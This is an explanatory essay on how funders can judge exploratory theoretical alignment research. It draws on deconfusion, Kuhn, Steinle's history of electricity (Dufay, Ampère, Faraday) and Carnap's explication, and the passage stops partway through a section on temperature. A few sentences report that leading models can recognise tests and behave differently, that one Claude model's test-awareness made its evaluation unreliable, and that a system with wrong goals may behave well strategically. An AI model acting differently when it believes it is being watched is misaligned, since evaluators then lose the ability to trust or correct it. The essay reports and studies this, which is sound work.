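# How to judge exploratory theoretical work in AI alignment before it has a theory of change

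## What is exploratory theoretical work in alignment, and why is it hard to judge?

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes behaviour, goals and values in its definition, but notes that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), people who use the word often disagree about which thing they are trying to align, as well as the standard it should meet. Some of them call a system aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks that users give it. In that sense, much alignment work is ordinary engineering, such as correcting a model that describes images wrongly. In a harder sense, alignment concerns what a system is aiming at, including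 in situations that its developers never tried.

In exploratory theoretical work on the harder reading, researchers look for the right concepts, regularities and questions before there is an accepted theory to test or apply. They are not yet trying to fix anything. Much of this work concerns how training shapes what an AI system learns to do.

### How training shapes a network

Most leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that passes data through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, a number that researchers call a weight. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. Developers start from random values and let an algorithm adjust them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the basic rule, gradient descent, in one line:

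θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θ is the set of all the network's weights and t is the step number. The loss L measures how badly the network does on its training data, and the gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The algorithm repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η controls the size of the step. Suppose a network has a single weight, starting at 0, and a loss of (θ − 3)². The gradient at 0 is −6, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, and so on toward 3, where the loss is zero. Training a large language model follows the same procedure, with billions of weights and a loss that measures how poorly the model predicts the next piece of text.

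The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the product of this first stage, pre-training, a base model. Developers then refine it, in part by reinforcement learning. Each output the model produces receives a score, which may come from human preferences or from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code. The algorithm then changes the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The network is trained only on the score, without a correct output to copy, and quite different ways of arriving at an output may earn the same score.

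"Learning dynamics" means how a network's weights, internal representations and behaviour change during training. Simon and colleagues point out that nothing in this process is hidden, since a researcher can know the architecture, data, objective and update rule exactly and can record every weight at every step. But so many weights change together and affect one another that even someone who knows the update rule exactly cannot predict what the trained network will do in an unfamiliar situation.

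That gap matters a great deal for alignment because developers choose the loss and the score, but they do not directly choose what the network comes to aim at, if it aims at anything. Watching the network behave well does not settle what it aims at either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with the wrong objective may behave well when doing so serves that objective.

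### Deconfusion

Nate Soares called one kind of exploratory work "deconfusion" in a 2018 research update for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he then led. He used the word to mean making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

His example is infinity. As a ten-year-old, he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and he wondered what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, though he was a lesser mathematician than they were, because he had learned the better concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since developed.

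Cantor's repair was to count two collections as equal in size if one can pair off their members with none left over. Suppose eight new items are put in front of the endless list 1, 2, 3 and so on. The new items pair with the numbers 1 to 8, the old 1 pairs with 9, the old 2 with 10, and the pairing never runs out. So 8 plus infinity is infinity in an exact sense. But removing all the even numbers from the original list leaves infinitely many numbers, while removing every number above 8 leaves only eight, even though both removed collections are the same size as the whole list. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single value, and the step that led to 8 = 0 was invalid. Cantor's new concept makes it possible to see that the child's second question had no answer.

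In *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (2021), Adam Shimi defined deconfusion as dissolving confusion by reducing an idea to better understood ones, with an application in mind. The application can simply be curiosity, and it settles which version of a vague idea the researcher needs. Shimi thought deconfusion was more common than its association with MIRI's abstract mathematics suggested. When a reader asked him whether any good alignment research was *not* deconfusion, he distinguished it from problem solving. Problem solving includes proposed solutions to alignment, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. It also includes most work by people who take a problem as already defined and try to solve it. One research programme can contain both kinds of work. Shimi counts Alex Turner's mathematical definition of power-seeking as deconfusion, but not the research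 in which Turner uses that definition.

Exploratory theoretical work is the wider category because it includes the search for regularities as well as for concepts. A recent example is *Physics of RL*, an online essay on learning dynamics. The essay presents a toy model (a deliberately simplified mathematical system) of how reinforcement learning might favour AI systems that reason about their own grading. It offers the model's quantities as "candidate vocabulary" and advises readers not to take the details too seriously.

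### A theory of change, written out

A funder who receives a proposal for such work will often ask for its theory of change: an explicit account of the steps by which the work would lead to a desired outcome. Another name for it is a path to impact. The usual parts appear in the Agile Initiative's *Our approach to Theory of change in research* (2026), a guide from a University of Oxford programme that runs short research projects for environmental policymakers. For a charity that plans to hand out mosquito nets, the main parts might read like this:

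1. Context: malaria kills children in the district, and few households own a net.
2. Inputs: money, nets, staff and trucks.
3. Activities: staff deliver nets to every household and show people how to hang them.
4. Outputs: households own nets.
5. Outcomes: families sleep under the nets, mosquitoes bite them less, and fewer people fall ill.
6. Impact: fewer children die.
7. Assumptions: people will use the nets for sleeping, and the local mosquitoes bite at night.

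Most of the value is in the links between one line and the next. For example, someone can go back after six months and count how many nets are hanging over beds. If people are using most of the nets for fishing instead, the charity knows which link failed.

Research fits the scheme less well. Staff at the Agile Initiative find that research teams have the most trouble writing outcomes, and acknowledge that nobody knows at the start what a project will discover. Still, researchers on an applied study usually know what form the answer will take. A team testing a new insecticide can write one chain of steps in case it works and another in case it doesn't.

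For a project that asks what it means for a network to have a goal, the context is easy to describe. Developers would like to know, for instance, whether a model is trying to stop people from getting administrator access to the server it runs on. The inputs are mostly salaries, and the activities are mostly thinking. The outputs are the first part that is hard to describe, because it is unclear what sort of thing the project would deliver.

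How to define and measure goal-directedness is unsettled. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure it objectively, and that any measurement reflects only how well some formal model fits the system. The paper starts from an existing definition, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that its choices can be predicted by assuming it optimises for that goal. A mouse that keeps turning toward the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. But if the cheese is removed, every route is equally good, so seeking looks the same as wandering. A technical fix may handle that case, but deciding how finely to describe the goal is a deeper problem. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. One can always add another condition to the description, and there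 is generally no easy way to tell which version the mouse is pursuing. Looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty, because researchers who train a detector on a network's internal activity must first decide which examples to label as having goals.

That conclusion may be too strong for practical purposes, since a measure that depends on a choice of model can still predict what a system will do. But whoever is right, the researcher cannot yet fill in the outcomes in a theory of change, because they depend on what the project finds. A workable definition in terms of behaviour would give evaluators a test, while one in terms of internal activity would give developers a detector they might run during training. If neither definition works, the most useful output may be advice to stop asking the question in that form.

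One can always write a vaguer theory of change. Simon and colleagues argue that a technology nobody can clearly describe is difficult to regulate, and that a theory identifying the relevant variables could help with oversight and control. This is plausible and a reason to want such a theory, but it leaves out who would act on the theory and what they would do, which the list about mosquito nets includes. The same argument could be made for nearly any proposal in the field, good or bad.

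### Why the work is hard to judge from outside

Even if a funder doesn't require a theory of change and asks only whether the work is good, that is hard to judge. The usual check would be to test the results on the systems they describe, but the AI systems of most concern may not exist yet. Shimi compares this to having to cure a disease that has not yet appeared, with no patients to examine and no way to try a drug. Scientists normally earn trust by testing predictions, and engineers by trying a design, watching it fail and trying again. Alignment researchers can use both methods, but without the usual guarantees, because every result on a present-day system needs a further argument that it will carry over to a later one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes the evidence on risks from future capabilities as coming from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies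 and theoretical analysis.

Shimi's comparison dates from 2021 and fits less well now, since some of the behaviour that worried theorists has turned up in working systems. Casper and colleagues report that some leading models can recognise a test and act differently because of it, which makes such behaviour harder to study. When the evaluation group Apollo Research tested one of Anthropic's Claude models, its outputs mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded the results could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

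Success can also change the question. If a patron in 1700 had paid for work on infinity and set the correct value of infinity minus infinity as the milestone, Cantor would have missed it. Soares's own questions in MIRI's 2018 update are similar. He suspects that some dangers arise only once an AI system is "reasoning about the real world", which a chess program is not, but he cannot say what the phrase means. He asks why a hunter-gatherer's beliefs about a forest full of spirits should count as a picture of the world when a chessboard does not. He thinks these questions are probably confused, and that stating the problem precisely would be half the work of solving it. A milestone written in today's terms would commit researchers to concepts they hope to discard. Success may also be hard to recognize because, as Soares complains, the result usually sounds obvious once someone has stated it.

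Shimi is more hopeful about checking. He would judge a new definition by whether it fits the original intuitions and whether it helps with the application. The test of usefulness works well when the application is definite, but he also counts curiosity as an application, and it is hard to see what definition would fail then. The infinity example is a problem for the test of fit. Most people before Cantor would have said that a whole is larger than any of its parts, but on Cantor's definition there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. A definition that fit every original intuition would have preserved the confusion about infinity.

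It is also hard to tell whether confused researchers are on their way to a new concept or getting nowhere, because both may show the same signs. The signs Shimi lists include contradicting oneself from one occasion to the next, arguing without finding the point of disagreement, and feeling that the available words do not fit. His own doctoral thesis, on the theory of distributed computing, contained hardly any of the new algorithms or impossibility results that his field expected, and neither he nor his advisers and reviewers knew what to do with it. He later decided that he had been doing deconfusion. He may be right, but an aimless thesis could have had the same reception.

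In MIRI's update, Soares appeals to the example of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with laboratory notes and diagrams on electricity and magnetism that he could not turn into a formal theory. James Clerk Maxwell later compressed them into three lines. Such notes can therefore be valuable, but the example gives readers little help in predicting which notes will lead to a theory, and historians seldom write about the ones that never did. Soares concedes much of this. He writes that, for now, one has to discern the gains in MIRI's work mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. By then MIRI had also decided to keep most of its new results private.

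Anyone who funds or directs such work has to decide whether it is progressing and whether to ask the researchers for a path to impact. These are separate decisions, because a project may make progress well before anyone can say what the result is for. Asking for a path may also change the work, since researchers who must supply one have a reason to prefer questions for which they can already write it.

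## How does research proceed before a field agrees on its concepts?

Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known answer in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, a set of past achievements from which they learn what makes a good problem and what counts as solving it. A geneticist, for example, does not have to defend the foundations of genetics in every paper. In a field without a paradigm, now called "pre-paradigmatic", everyone has to start from the foundations, and rival schools disagree about what those are. Each school explains the facts that suit it and puts off the rest.

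Kuhn's main example was research on electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century. Some investigators thought attraction was the basic effect and treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic. Still others focused on how electricity travels along a thread or wire, and pictured it as a fluid. Most of them read one another's work, but they did not agree on which facts a theory had to explain.

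Before a field agrees on its concepts, researchers have trouble telling which facts matter, so they collect whatever is readily available. *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, an online essay, applies this part of Kuhn's account to interpretability, the research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. The essay repeats his warning that early fact-gathering is close to random, and that a reasonable researcher may reach "any one of a number of incompatible conclusions". In one of its examples, a network stores two things about each animal, its leg length and its tail length. Interpretability researchers often use a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate "features", and here the tool may well return one feature for giraffes, another for dogs and another for snakes. These look sensible, and a researcher could easily conclude that the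 network sorts animals by species, when it has stored two lengths.

On Kuhn's account, this period ends when one approach does better than its rivals at solving a few problems that practitioners already regard as acute. In electricity, that approach was Benjamin Franklin's, around 1750. He treated electricity as a single fluid, and a body could have too much or too little of it. This let him explain the Leyden jar, a glass jar that stored a charge and gave alarming shocks. Earlier theories could hardly account for it.

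### The dispute over the label

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, but they disagree about what that implies. People can use the label as an excuse, arguing that no test of their work could be fair if nobody agrees on the standards. The alignment researcher John Wentworth drew the milder lesson that people in such a field should put a lot of effort into explaining their frames, tools and strategy, because ideas have to spread before a paradigm can form.

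Alex Turner, whose definition of power-seeking was an earlier example of deconfusion, is more critical of the term. He suspects that terms like "pre-paradigmatic" and "deconfusion" are used to protect much alignment theorizing from falsification. He also thinks it no coincidence that many of the field's standard ideas make no testable predictions until AI has begun its final rapid rise. That second complaint has lost some force, since behaviour that theorists worried about has appeared in working systems. The first is harder to dismiss, because people can apply these terms to bad work as well as good.

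Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks the popular use of the label misreads Kuhn. On his reading, a field arrives at a paradigm when one school produces results that the others have to find impressive, not when the schools explain themselves to one another and settle on an average of their views. Kwa therefore advises researchers to learn which problems the other camps consider important and work on those problems using their own methods. He counts five camps in alignment, from Nate Soares's to that of the interpretability researcher David Bau.

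This advice at least gives a funder something to ask for, but it describes how a contest between schools ends. Kwa adds that researchers must first develop their frames far enough to solve some problems with them. Exploratory work mostly belongs to that earlier stage, where the advice is of little help. The advice also assumes that the problems the camps find acute are well posed, and the puzzle about infinity minus infinity was not.

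Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that interpretability already has a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and from older research on neural networks as models of the mind. He counts two "waves" of work within it and says the second has recently run into a crisis. A reader, Adam Shai, asked what the median researcher should do differently if Sharkey was right. Sharkey replied that whether a field is paradigmatic is partly a matter of perspective, and that he was not sure it had much bearing on action. If so, a funder learns little from whether a field is called pre-paradigmatic, and would benefit more from knowing what competent research looks like when the concepts are missing.

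### Steinle's guidelines

In *Entering New Fields*, the historian of science Friedrich Steinle (1997) studied periods when researchers had no theory, and sometimes no conceptual framework, to work with. Many of his cases come from the history of electricity, which Kuhn also used as his illustration. Steinle found a good deal of order in this research, which he called exploratory experimentation. He was arguing against the view, long standard among philosophers, that experiments matter only as tests of hypotheses. Researchers can't test a hypothesis until they can state it, and that takes a settled vocabulary. *Challenging Established Concepts* (Steinle 2002) opens with the immunologist Ludwik Fleck's remark that the newer a field is, the less well defined its experiments are. Fleck thought experiments become well defined only once they rest on a system of earlier decisions, which researchers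 then stop noticing.

Steinle's guidelines are easiest to find in a summary by the philosopher Kevin Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*. Put as instructions, they come to roughly this:

1. Vary many conditions systematically while watching the same effect.
2. Find out which conditions the effect cannot do without, and which only strengthen or weaken it.
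3. Look for stable rules, often of the form "if this, then that".
4. Where no rule fits, revise the concepts in which you are trying to state it.
5. Build a simple arrangement that contains only the indispensable conditions, so that anyone can see the rule at work.

Someone playing with apparatus to pass the time might also do the first of these. The others require a record of what has already been tried and a willingness to choose the next step based on the results.

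### Dufay's two electricities

Charles Dufay, a chemist who ran the royal botanical garden in Paris, began studying electricity in the early 1730s, when the word covered only what is now called static electricity. Experimenters rubbed a long glass tube, which then attracted scraps of paper or gold leaf. Since 1600, researchers had kept one list of materials that could do this when rubbed and another of materials that could not.

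Dufay began with the two lists. Others had reported that warmth and dryness helped, so he pushed both to extremes and tried every material he could get. *Handout #2*, a teaching sheet on his work, reprints a passage in which he describes heating and rubbing boxwood until it was almost brown, while cork needed only moderate warmth. He moved one material after another from the second list to the first, until little remained on the second except metals, liquids and things that soften when heated. He then asked which bodies could take electricity from another body. Stephen Gray, in England, had electrified a dish of water by holding a rubbed tube near it. Dufay set ice, a glowing coal and everything else he could think of on a dry glass stand, brought the tube close, and found that all of them became electric. The materials that rubbing had affected least took up the most electricity.

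For more than a century people had been asking which materials were electric. They now knew that nearly all of them were, so there was little point in extending the list.

Dufay next studied repulsion. Otto von Guericke had described a feather that flew away from a rubbed ball of sulphur, but other researchers suspected that neighbouring objects were pulling the feather. Dufay changed the surroundings, and the feather or gold leaf still moved away. He could even keep a piece of gold leaf floating above the glass tube for some time, which is hard to explain by attraction to nearby objects.

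This left him with the harder question of when electrified bodies attract and when they repel. According to *Charles dú Fay*, a teaching case by Henke and Höttecke that draws on Steinle's research, he varied how he electrified the bodies and how strongly, their size and material, the surface they rested on, the distance between them, and the presence of other bodies nearby. The results remained confusing over hundreds of trials, but one rule emerged for a special case. An electrified body attracts a body that is not electrified, gives it some electricity when the two come close, and from then on repels it.

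Dufay explains the rule in a letter that Williams quotes in *A History of Science*. The tube attracts the gold leaf, electrifies it and drives it off. If the floating leaf then touches another object, it loses its electricity, and the tube attracts it again. Experimenters who had not noticed the touch would have seen the leaf change direction for no apparent reason. Dufay thought the rule explained a great part of the "caprices" of electrical experiments, but it covered only pairs in which one body had electrified the other.

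So he asked whether every electrified body would repel an electrified leaf. With the leaf floating above the glass tube, he brought up a third body that he had rubbed separately. Glass repelled the leaf, but copal, a hard resin, attracted it. The result astonished him, because both bodies were electrified, and until then people had recognized only differences of strength between electrified bodies.

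Dufay then tested other materials and found that they fell into two groups. Glass, rock crystal, wool and animal hair were in one, and amber, copal, silk and paper were in the other. Two electrified silk ribbons repel each other, and so do two woollen threads, but a silk thread and a woollen thread attract. Dufay proposed that there were two electricities, which he named vitreous, after glass, and resinous. Bodies with the same kind repel each other, and bodies with different kinds attract.

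The proposal rules out three strongly electrified bodies that all attract one another. With only two kinds of electricity, at least two of the three must have the same kind, and so repel each other. A third kind would allow this. The earlier rule is a special case of the proposal, because a body that takes its electricity from the glass tube takes the vitreous kind, and the tube then repels it as it would anything else of that kind.

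Dufay also reduced the matter to a simple test. Electrify a silk thread, which is resinous, and hold an electrified body near it: if the thread moves toward the body, the body is vitreous, and if it moves away, the body is resinous. He warned that both must be strongly electrified, because a weakly electrified body will be attracted even to its own kind. He could not explain why. (The stronger charge rearranges the charges in the weaker body, an effect now called induction.)

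In the letter, Dufay credits "chance" with throwing this second principle in his way. This is partly right, since he had no theory that predicted what copal would do. But as Henke and Höttecke point out, the gold-leaf trial would have meant little without the hundreds of trials before it. Someone who still doubted that repulsion existed, or who had no rule for when to expect it, would have seen just another erratic result.

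Dufay's result was partly wrong. He thought that the kind of electricity depended only on the material of the rubbed body, but Williams relates that about twenty years later an English experimenter produced both kinds on a single glass tube. The kind also depends on the state of the surface and on what one rubs it with. Dufay seems to have taken the rubbing material for granted, since he wrote that one could rub bodies "on any sort of cloth", though he had varied almost everything else. His sorting of materials needed correction, but the division of electrified states into two opposed kinds has lasted. Franklin kept it, though he explained it differently and renamed the kinds positive and negative.

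Steinle reads Dufay as avoiding hidden causes and looking for order among the effects themselves. Henke and Höttecke also credit him with a theory of two invisible fluids, but Steinle's reading is more convincing because the rules and test in Dufay's letter don't require any fluid. This may be why the two electricities were accepted so easily. By 1739 a Dutch textbook presented them as plain facts of experience, while physicists went on arguing about fluids into the next century.

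Dufay was one of the experimenters Kuhn had in mind when he described the study of electricity before it had a paradigm. His case shows that research without a paradigm can produce something that outlasts later paradigms. It doesn't show that the whole field was orderly, and many of his contemporaries may have been collecting curiosities. The case also supports Kwa's view more than one might expect. Dufay's work on the lists settled a question that everyone in the field recognized, and it would have impressed them whatever they thought about the nature of electricity. But his more important finding, that there are two kinds of electricity, answered a question nobody else had been asking.

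### Ampère and Faraday

In July 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire carrying an electric current would move a compass needle. Steinle's *„Electrischer Conflict“ mit Potential* recounts that people had looked for such an effect for twenty years and that some had declared it impossible. The experiment was easy to repeat but hard to describe. Steinle's *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016) reports that early accounts could take half a page to set out an arrangement of one battery, one wire and one needle. They gave the positions of the battery and the experimenter by the points of the compass. Physicists were used to thinking in terms of attraction and repulsion, and a needle that turned sideways to a wire did not obviously show either.

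André-Marie Ampère, a professor of mathematics in Paris, began work on the problem that September. The earth's magnetism also turned the needle, so he mounted it in a way that prevented this. With only the current acting, the needle settled at right angles to the wire. To state which way it pointed, he imagined a person lying along the wire, facing the needle, with the current running from feet to head. The needle's north end then always points to that person's left. This one-sentence rule replaced the half page and held for a wire in any position.

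Steinle finds that Ampère reached his main conceptual innovations in about three weeks and had no clearly defined research programme until the end of that period. Historians had missed this exploratory phase, partly because Ampère later described his work differently and partly because the notes were hard to find. Researchers generally write up their work using concepts they did not have while doing it, so published accounts leave out the exploration. Laboratory records and loose notes are a better guide to how a project is going, but funders seldom see them.

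Michael Faraday, then a laboratory assistant in London, began working on electromagnetism in 1821, after starting to write a survey of what others had found. That autumn he made a current-carrying wire circle continuously around the pole of a magnet. He then took this rotation as his simple case and tried to explain the more complicated attractions and repulsions in terms of it. Steinle thinks earlier historians overlooked how much of Faraday's method consisted of reducing effects to a simple case and sorting the known effects after his discovery.

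Ampère and Faraday worked on the same effect, partly aware of each other, but developed incompatible concepts. Ampère explained it by forces acting at a distance between tiny pieces of current, while Faraday came to explain it by lines of force in the space around wires and magnets. Steinle's history therefore contradicts only part of Kuhn's description. The exploration was orderly rather than random, but it still led to conclusions that did not fit together, and physicists took decades to sort them out.

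Faraday's reception is also evidence against judging this sort of work by whether it impresses rival camps. His contemporaries universally acclaimed his experimental discoveries, but most of those who knew of his concepts found them nearly unintelligible until Maxwell began to put them into mathematics in the late 1850s. A panel of leading physicists in 1840 would have praised the discoveries and advised him to drop the lines of force.

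### Is "exploratory" a useful category?

Once philosophers had the term, they found exploratory experiments in many places, and the category became loose. Elliott tried to organize it using a case from toxicology. Toxicologists normally expect the harm from a substance to grow with its dose, which they measure by mass. This can fail for very small particles. Grinding a substance into grains a tenth as wide gives the same mass ten times the surface area, so half the mass still has five times the original surface area and may do more harm. Researchers did not know which property should replace mass, so a working group in 2005 proposed measuring more than a dozen, including size, shape, surface charge, porosity and how the material had been stored, across many kinds of tissue.

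Elliott sorts such work along three dimensions. The first is its aim, which may be to find regularities, as with Dufay, to isolate some entity, to develop an instrument or simulation, or to find out what is wrong with an accepted rule. The second is the role of theory. Steinle's cases involve about as little theory as research can, and Elliott compares them with Kuhn's science before paradigms. A biologist who scans thousands of genes relies on a lot of background theory but has no particular hypothesis about which gene matters. In the toxicology case, researchers use the old theory as a foil and look for where it fails. The third dimension is the method of variation. Researchers can change conditions one at a time, study the same thing with many techniques, or collect large amounts of data at once and search for patterns.

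Work on how networks learn can fall almost anywhere in this scheme. A researcher who trains hundreds of small networks under different settings and looks for a rule is close to Dufay. Someone who studies why an accepted rule fails for larger networks is closer to the toxicologists. Asking both for the same kind of evidence would be a mistake, because the second already has a theory for judging which results are surprising.

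Beauchemin and Staley's *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation* reports a more basic objection, raised in 2016 by the philosopher of science Jutta Schickore. In her view, the term identified a gap in the philosophy of experiment but didn't fill it. Historians can now describe what Ampère did with his needle and call it exploratory, but they have not explained how working this way justifies the conclusions, or how that justification differs from the familiar kind, in which one proposes a hypothesis and tries to refute it.

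Dufay's own case gives the objection some support. His decisive trial looks very much like a test, since he asked whether his rule held for all electrified bodies and copal refuted it. A follower of Karl Popper, the philosopher who made refutation the mark of science, could say that the hundreds of earlier trials only supplied Dufay with a hypothesis. This seems right about the one trial, but it leaves out the work of replacing the rule, which the refutation didn't do for him. "Electrified bodies sometimes attract each other" would have fitted the facts, but Dufay still had to find the division that would give a rule for when they do.

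Beauchemin and Staley respond to Schickore by no longer trying to identify exploratory experiments by their inner features. In their example, some searches at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, test a specific theory of new particles, and others look for anything that departs from known physics. They argue that a checklist (no prior prediction under test, varied conditions, new concepts, only certain uses of theory) either fails to separate the two or doesn't explain why the difference matters. The difference lies in what the physicists are trying to achieve and which errors they can tolerate. On their account, all inquiry alternates between using a resource and criticizing it. The results deserve trust when the criticism fits the aim, and exploration changes which risks one should worry about.

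Dufay used a silk thread to sort other bodies, noticed that weak charges gave false readings, and changed his procedure. This check did not test a theory of electricity, but without it his classification would have been worthless. A critic could still call it a test of a small hypothesis about threads, but then "test" would cover nearly everything a careful person does, and Schickore's contrast would disappear for a different reason. Exploratory work has its own errors to guard against, and someone judging a project can ask whether the researchers are guarding against them.

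In psychology, "exploratory" has a much looser meaning. After many published findings failed to replicate, reformers asked researchers to register their hypotheses and analyses in advance, so that nobody could pass off a pattern found afterwards as a prediction. An influential 2012 proposal by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues let researchers keep running statistically invalid tests on data they had already seen, as long as they labelled the results exploratory. Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, think this is too lenient. If someone tests 100 pairs of unrelated measurements at the usual 5 percent threshold, about five will look related by chance. Labelling those five exploratory does not make them good leads, and if a paper reports only those five, readers cannot see that the other 95 tests found nothing.

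Feest and Devezer compare research to an expedition, which needs a plan, equipment and some idea of the terrain. They think good exploration maps unknown ground in a planned and systematic way, and reports dull and negative findings too. It also depends on theory, since a researcher needs at least rudimentary concepts to decide what to measure. They want researchers to state these assumptions openly and defend them, because otherwise bias gets in unexamined. Dufay's "any sort of cloth" is an assumption of this kind.

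They also extend the idea from experiments to models, which matters for alignment because much of its exploratory work is theoretical. A researcher can vary the settings of a toy model much as Dufay varied his materials, and can learn which assumptions produce an effect and which make no difference. But a toy model can surprise its maker only with consequences of what the maker put in, while copal could behave in a way that nothing in Dufay's thinking allowed for. At some point, therefore, the researcher has to compare the toy model with a trained network.

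### Telling exploration from aimless variation

An outsider can judge a project after six months or a year without knowing what the results will eventually be for, partly by checking whether the researchers can name conditions that turned out not to matter. Varying conditions aimlessly only adds to the list of factors that might be important. Dufay's work shortened that list, and in the toxicology case, researchers measured so many properties to find out which ones to ignore.

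The rules should also have stated limits, and later rules should explain earlier ones. Dufay knew that his first rule covered only bodies that had electrified one another, and his second rule explained why the first held for those bodies. A project with six unrelated findings may just be at an early stage. It is a bad sign if, two years later, those six are still unrelated and the project has added nine more.

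Exceptions are perhaps the most telling thing to ask a researcher about. One who is exploring well can say which result fit their ideas worst and what they changed because of it. The same question works for pure theory, where the exceptions are counterexamples. The mouse whose cheese has gone is a counterexample to one definition of goal-directedness, roughly as copal was to the idea of a single electricity. A theorist who has found no counterexamples in a year has probably not been looking for them.

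Another question is whether the effect depends on a single method of observation. Richard Burian, a philosopher of biology who arrived at the idea of exploratory experiments independently of Steinle, studied how the biologist Jean Brachet located nucleic acids in cells before anyone understood what they did. According to Beauchemin and Staley, Burian thought it was central to have many techniques that could be checked against one another. Brachet could then be confident that he had found the same substance again, even while he was unsure of its function. An interpretability researcher with a new "feature" is in a similar position. If the feature appears under only one tool, it may be an artifact of that tool.

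Good exploration also tends to get easier to explain. The half-page report shrinks to a sentence about a person lying along a wire, and hundreds of trials lead to a silk-thread test that a stranger can use. New vocabulary alone is a poor sign of progress, since confused researchers coin terms freely. It is a better sign when the researchers can point to results they could not state in the old terms, although judging whether the new concept is better requires separate criteria.

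These signs can appear fairly quickly. Dufay did most of his electrical work in about a year and a half, and Steinle's study of Faraday covers four months. But the signs come from cases that historians chose because the work succeeded, so we cannot use those cases to learn how often the signs mislead. The signs are also not enough to choose between good explorers. Ampère and Faraday would both have shown these signs in 1821, and a funder with money for only one of them would have needed some other reason to choose.

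## How can one tell that a concept has improved?

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known criteria in 1950. He called the replacement of a vague concept by a more exact one "explication", and he wanted four things from the replacement:

1. Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
2. Exactness: it has precise rules of use, which connect it to other scientific concepts.
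3. Fruitfulness: people can use it to state many general laws or, in logic and mathematics, to prove many theorems.
4. Simplicity: it is no more complicated than the other three require.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* points out that Carnap's four criteria all come in degrees and can conflict. Carnap's example was "fish", which in ordinary speech once covered whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excluded whales. The new concept matched older usage less closely, but learning that an animal is a fish in the new sense lets someone infer a good deal about its heart and skeleton, whereas learning only that it lives in the sea and swims supports far fewer inferences.

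A concept can be made exact without becoming useful. Suppose we define a fish as any animal that weighs more than three grams and spends at least 51 percent of its life under water. Two people with a scale and a stopwatch would agree on every case, but the definition would be useless to zoologists. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, rank fruitfulness above exactness for this reason. They also think fruitfulness is in tension with similarity to the old concept, since nobody would learn anything from a new concept that matched the old one perfectly.

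Exactness helps when one word covers two ideas. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that a few plausible assumptions about confirmation imply that every statement confirms every other. In a simplified version of the argument, the fact that it is raining supports the claim "it is raining and the moon is made of cheese", because it establishes half of that claim. The claim implies that the moon is made of cheese, so rain would be evidence that the moon is made of cheese.

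Carnap separated two meanings. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis, and P(H | E) for its probability given the evidence E:

- E makes H probable: P(H | E) is above some threshold, such as 0.9.
- E adds support to H: P(H | E) is greater than P(H).

The first step of the argument is valid if we mean added support, since rain raises the probability of the joint claim. The second step is valid if we mean high probability, since anything that makes a joint claim probable makes each half probable too. But neither meaning makes both steps valid, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

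Another philosopher, Peter Strawson, objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many such problems came from vague wording, so one that disappears under better wording was never real. His reply fits the child's puzzle about infinity minus infinity, but it is too easy as a general defence, because anyone who has swapped a hard question for a simple one can say the same. Carnap's procedure has a better safeguard. Before defining anything, the researcher lists examples of the uses that the new concept should cover and of those it may drop, so an outsider can later check the definition against the list.

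### How temperature became a number

Carnap thought concepts often develop as temperature did, from "warm" to "warmer than" to "25 degrees". Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, wrote a 2004 book on how people developed the concept of temperature in this way, and the lecture notes in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* set out his case with much of the original data. This was difficult because people could check a thermometer only against something whose temperature they already knew, and they needed a thermometer to know it.

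People first judged temperature by touch, which is inconsistent. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then move both to a lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The fluid in a thermoscope, a tube with no numbers on it, settles at a single level in that bowl. People trusted the thermoscope because its fluid usually rose when things felt warmer. They then relied on it instead of touch when touch gave conflicting results.

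A numerical temperature scale required fixed points, things that are always at the same temperature. Isaac Newton used melting snow and the heat of blood. Others proposed melting butter or the cellars of the Paris Observatory. A thermoscope could show that a choice was bad, because its fluid would stand at different heights on different occasions.

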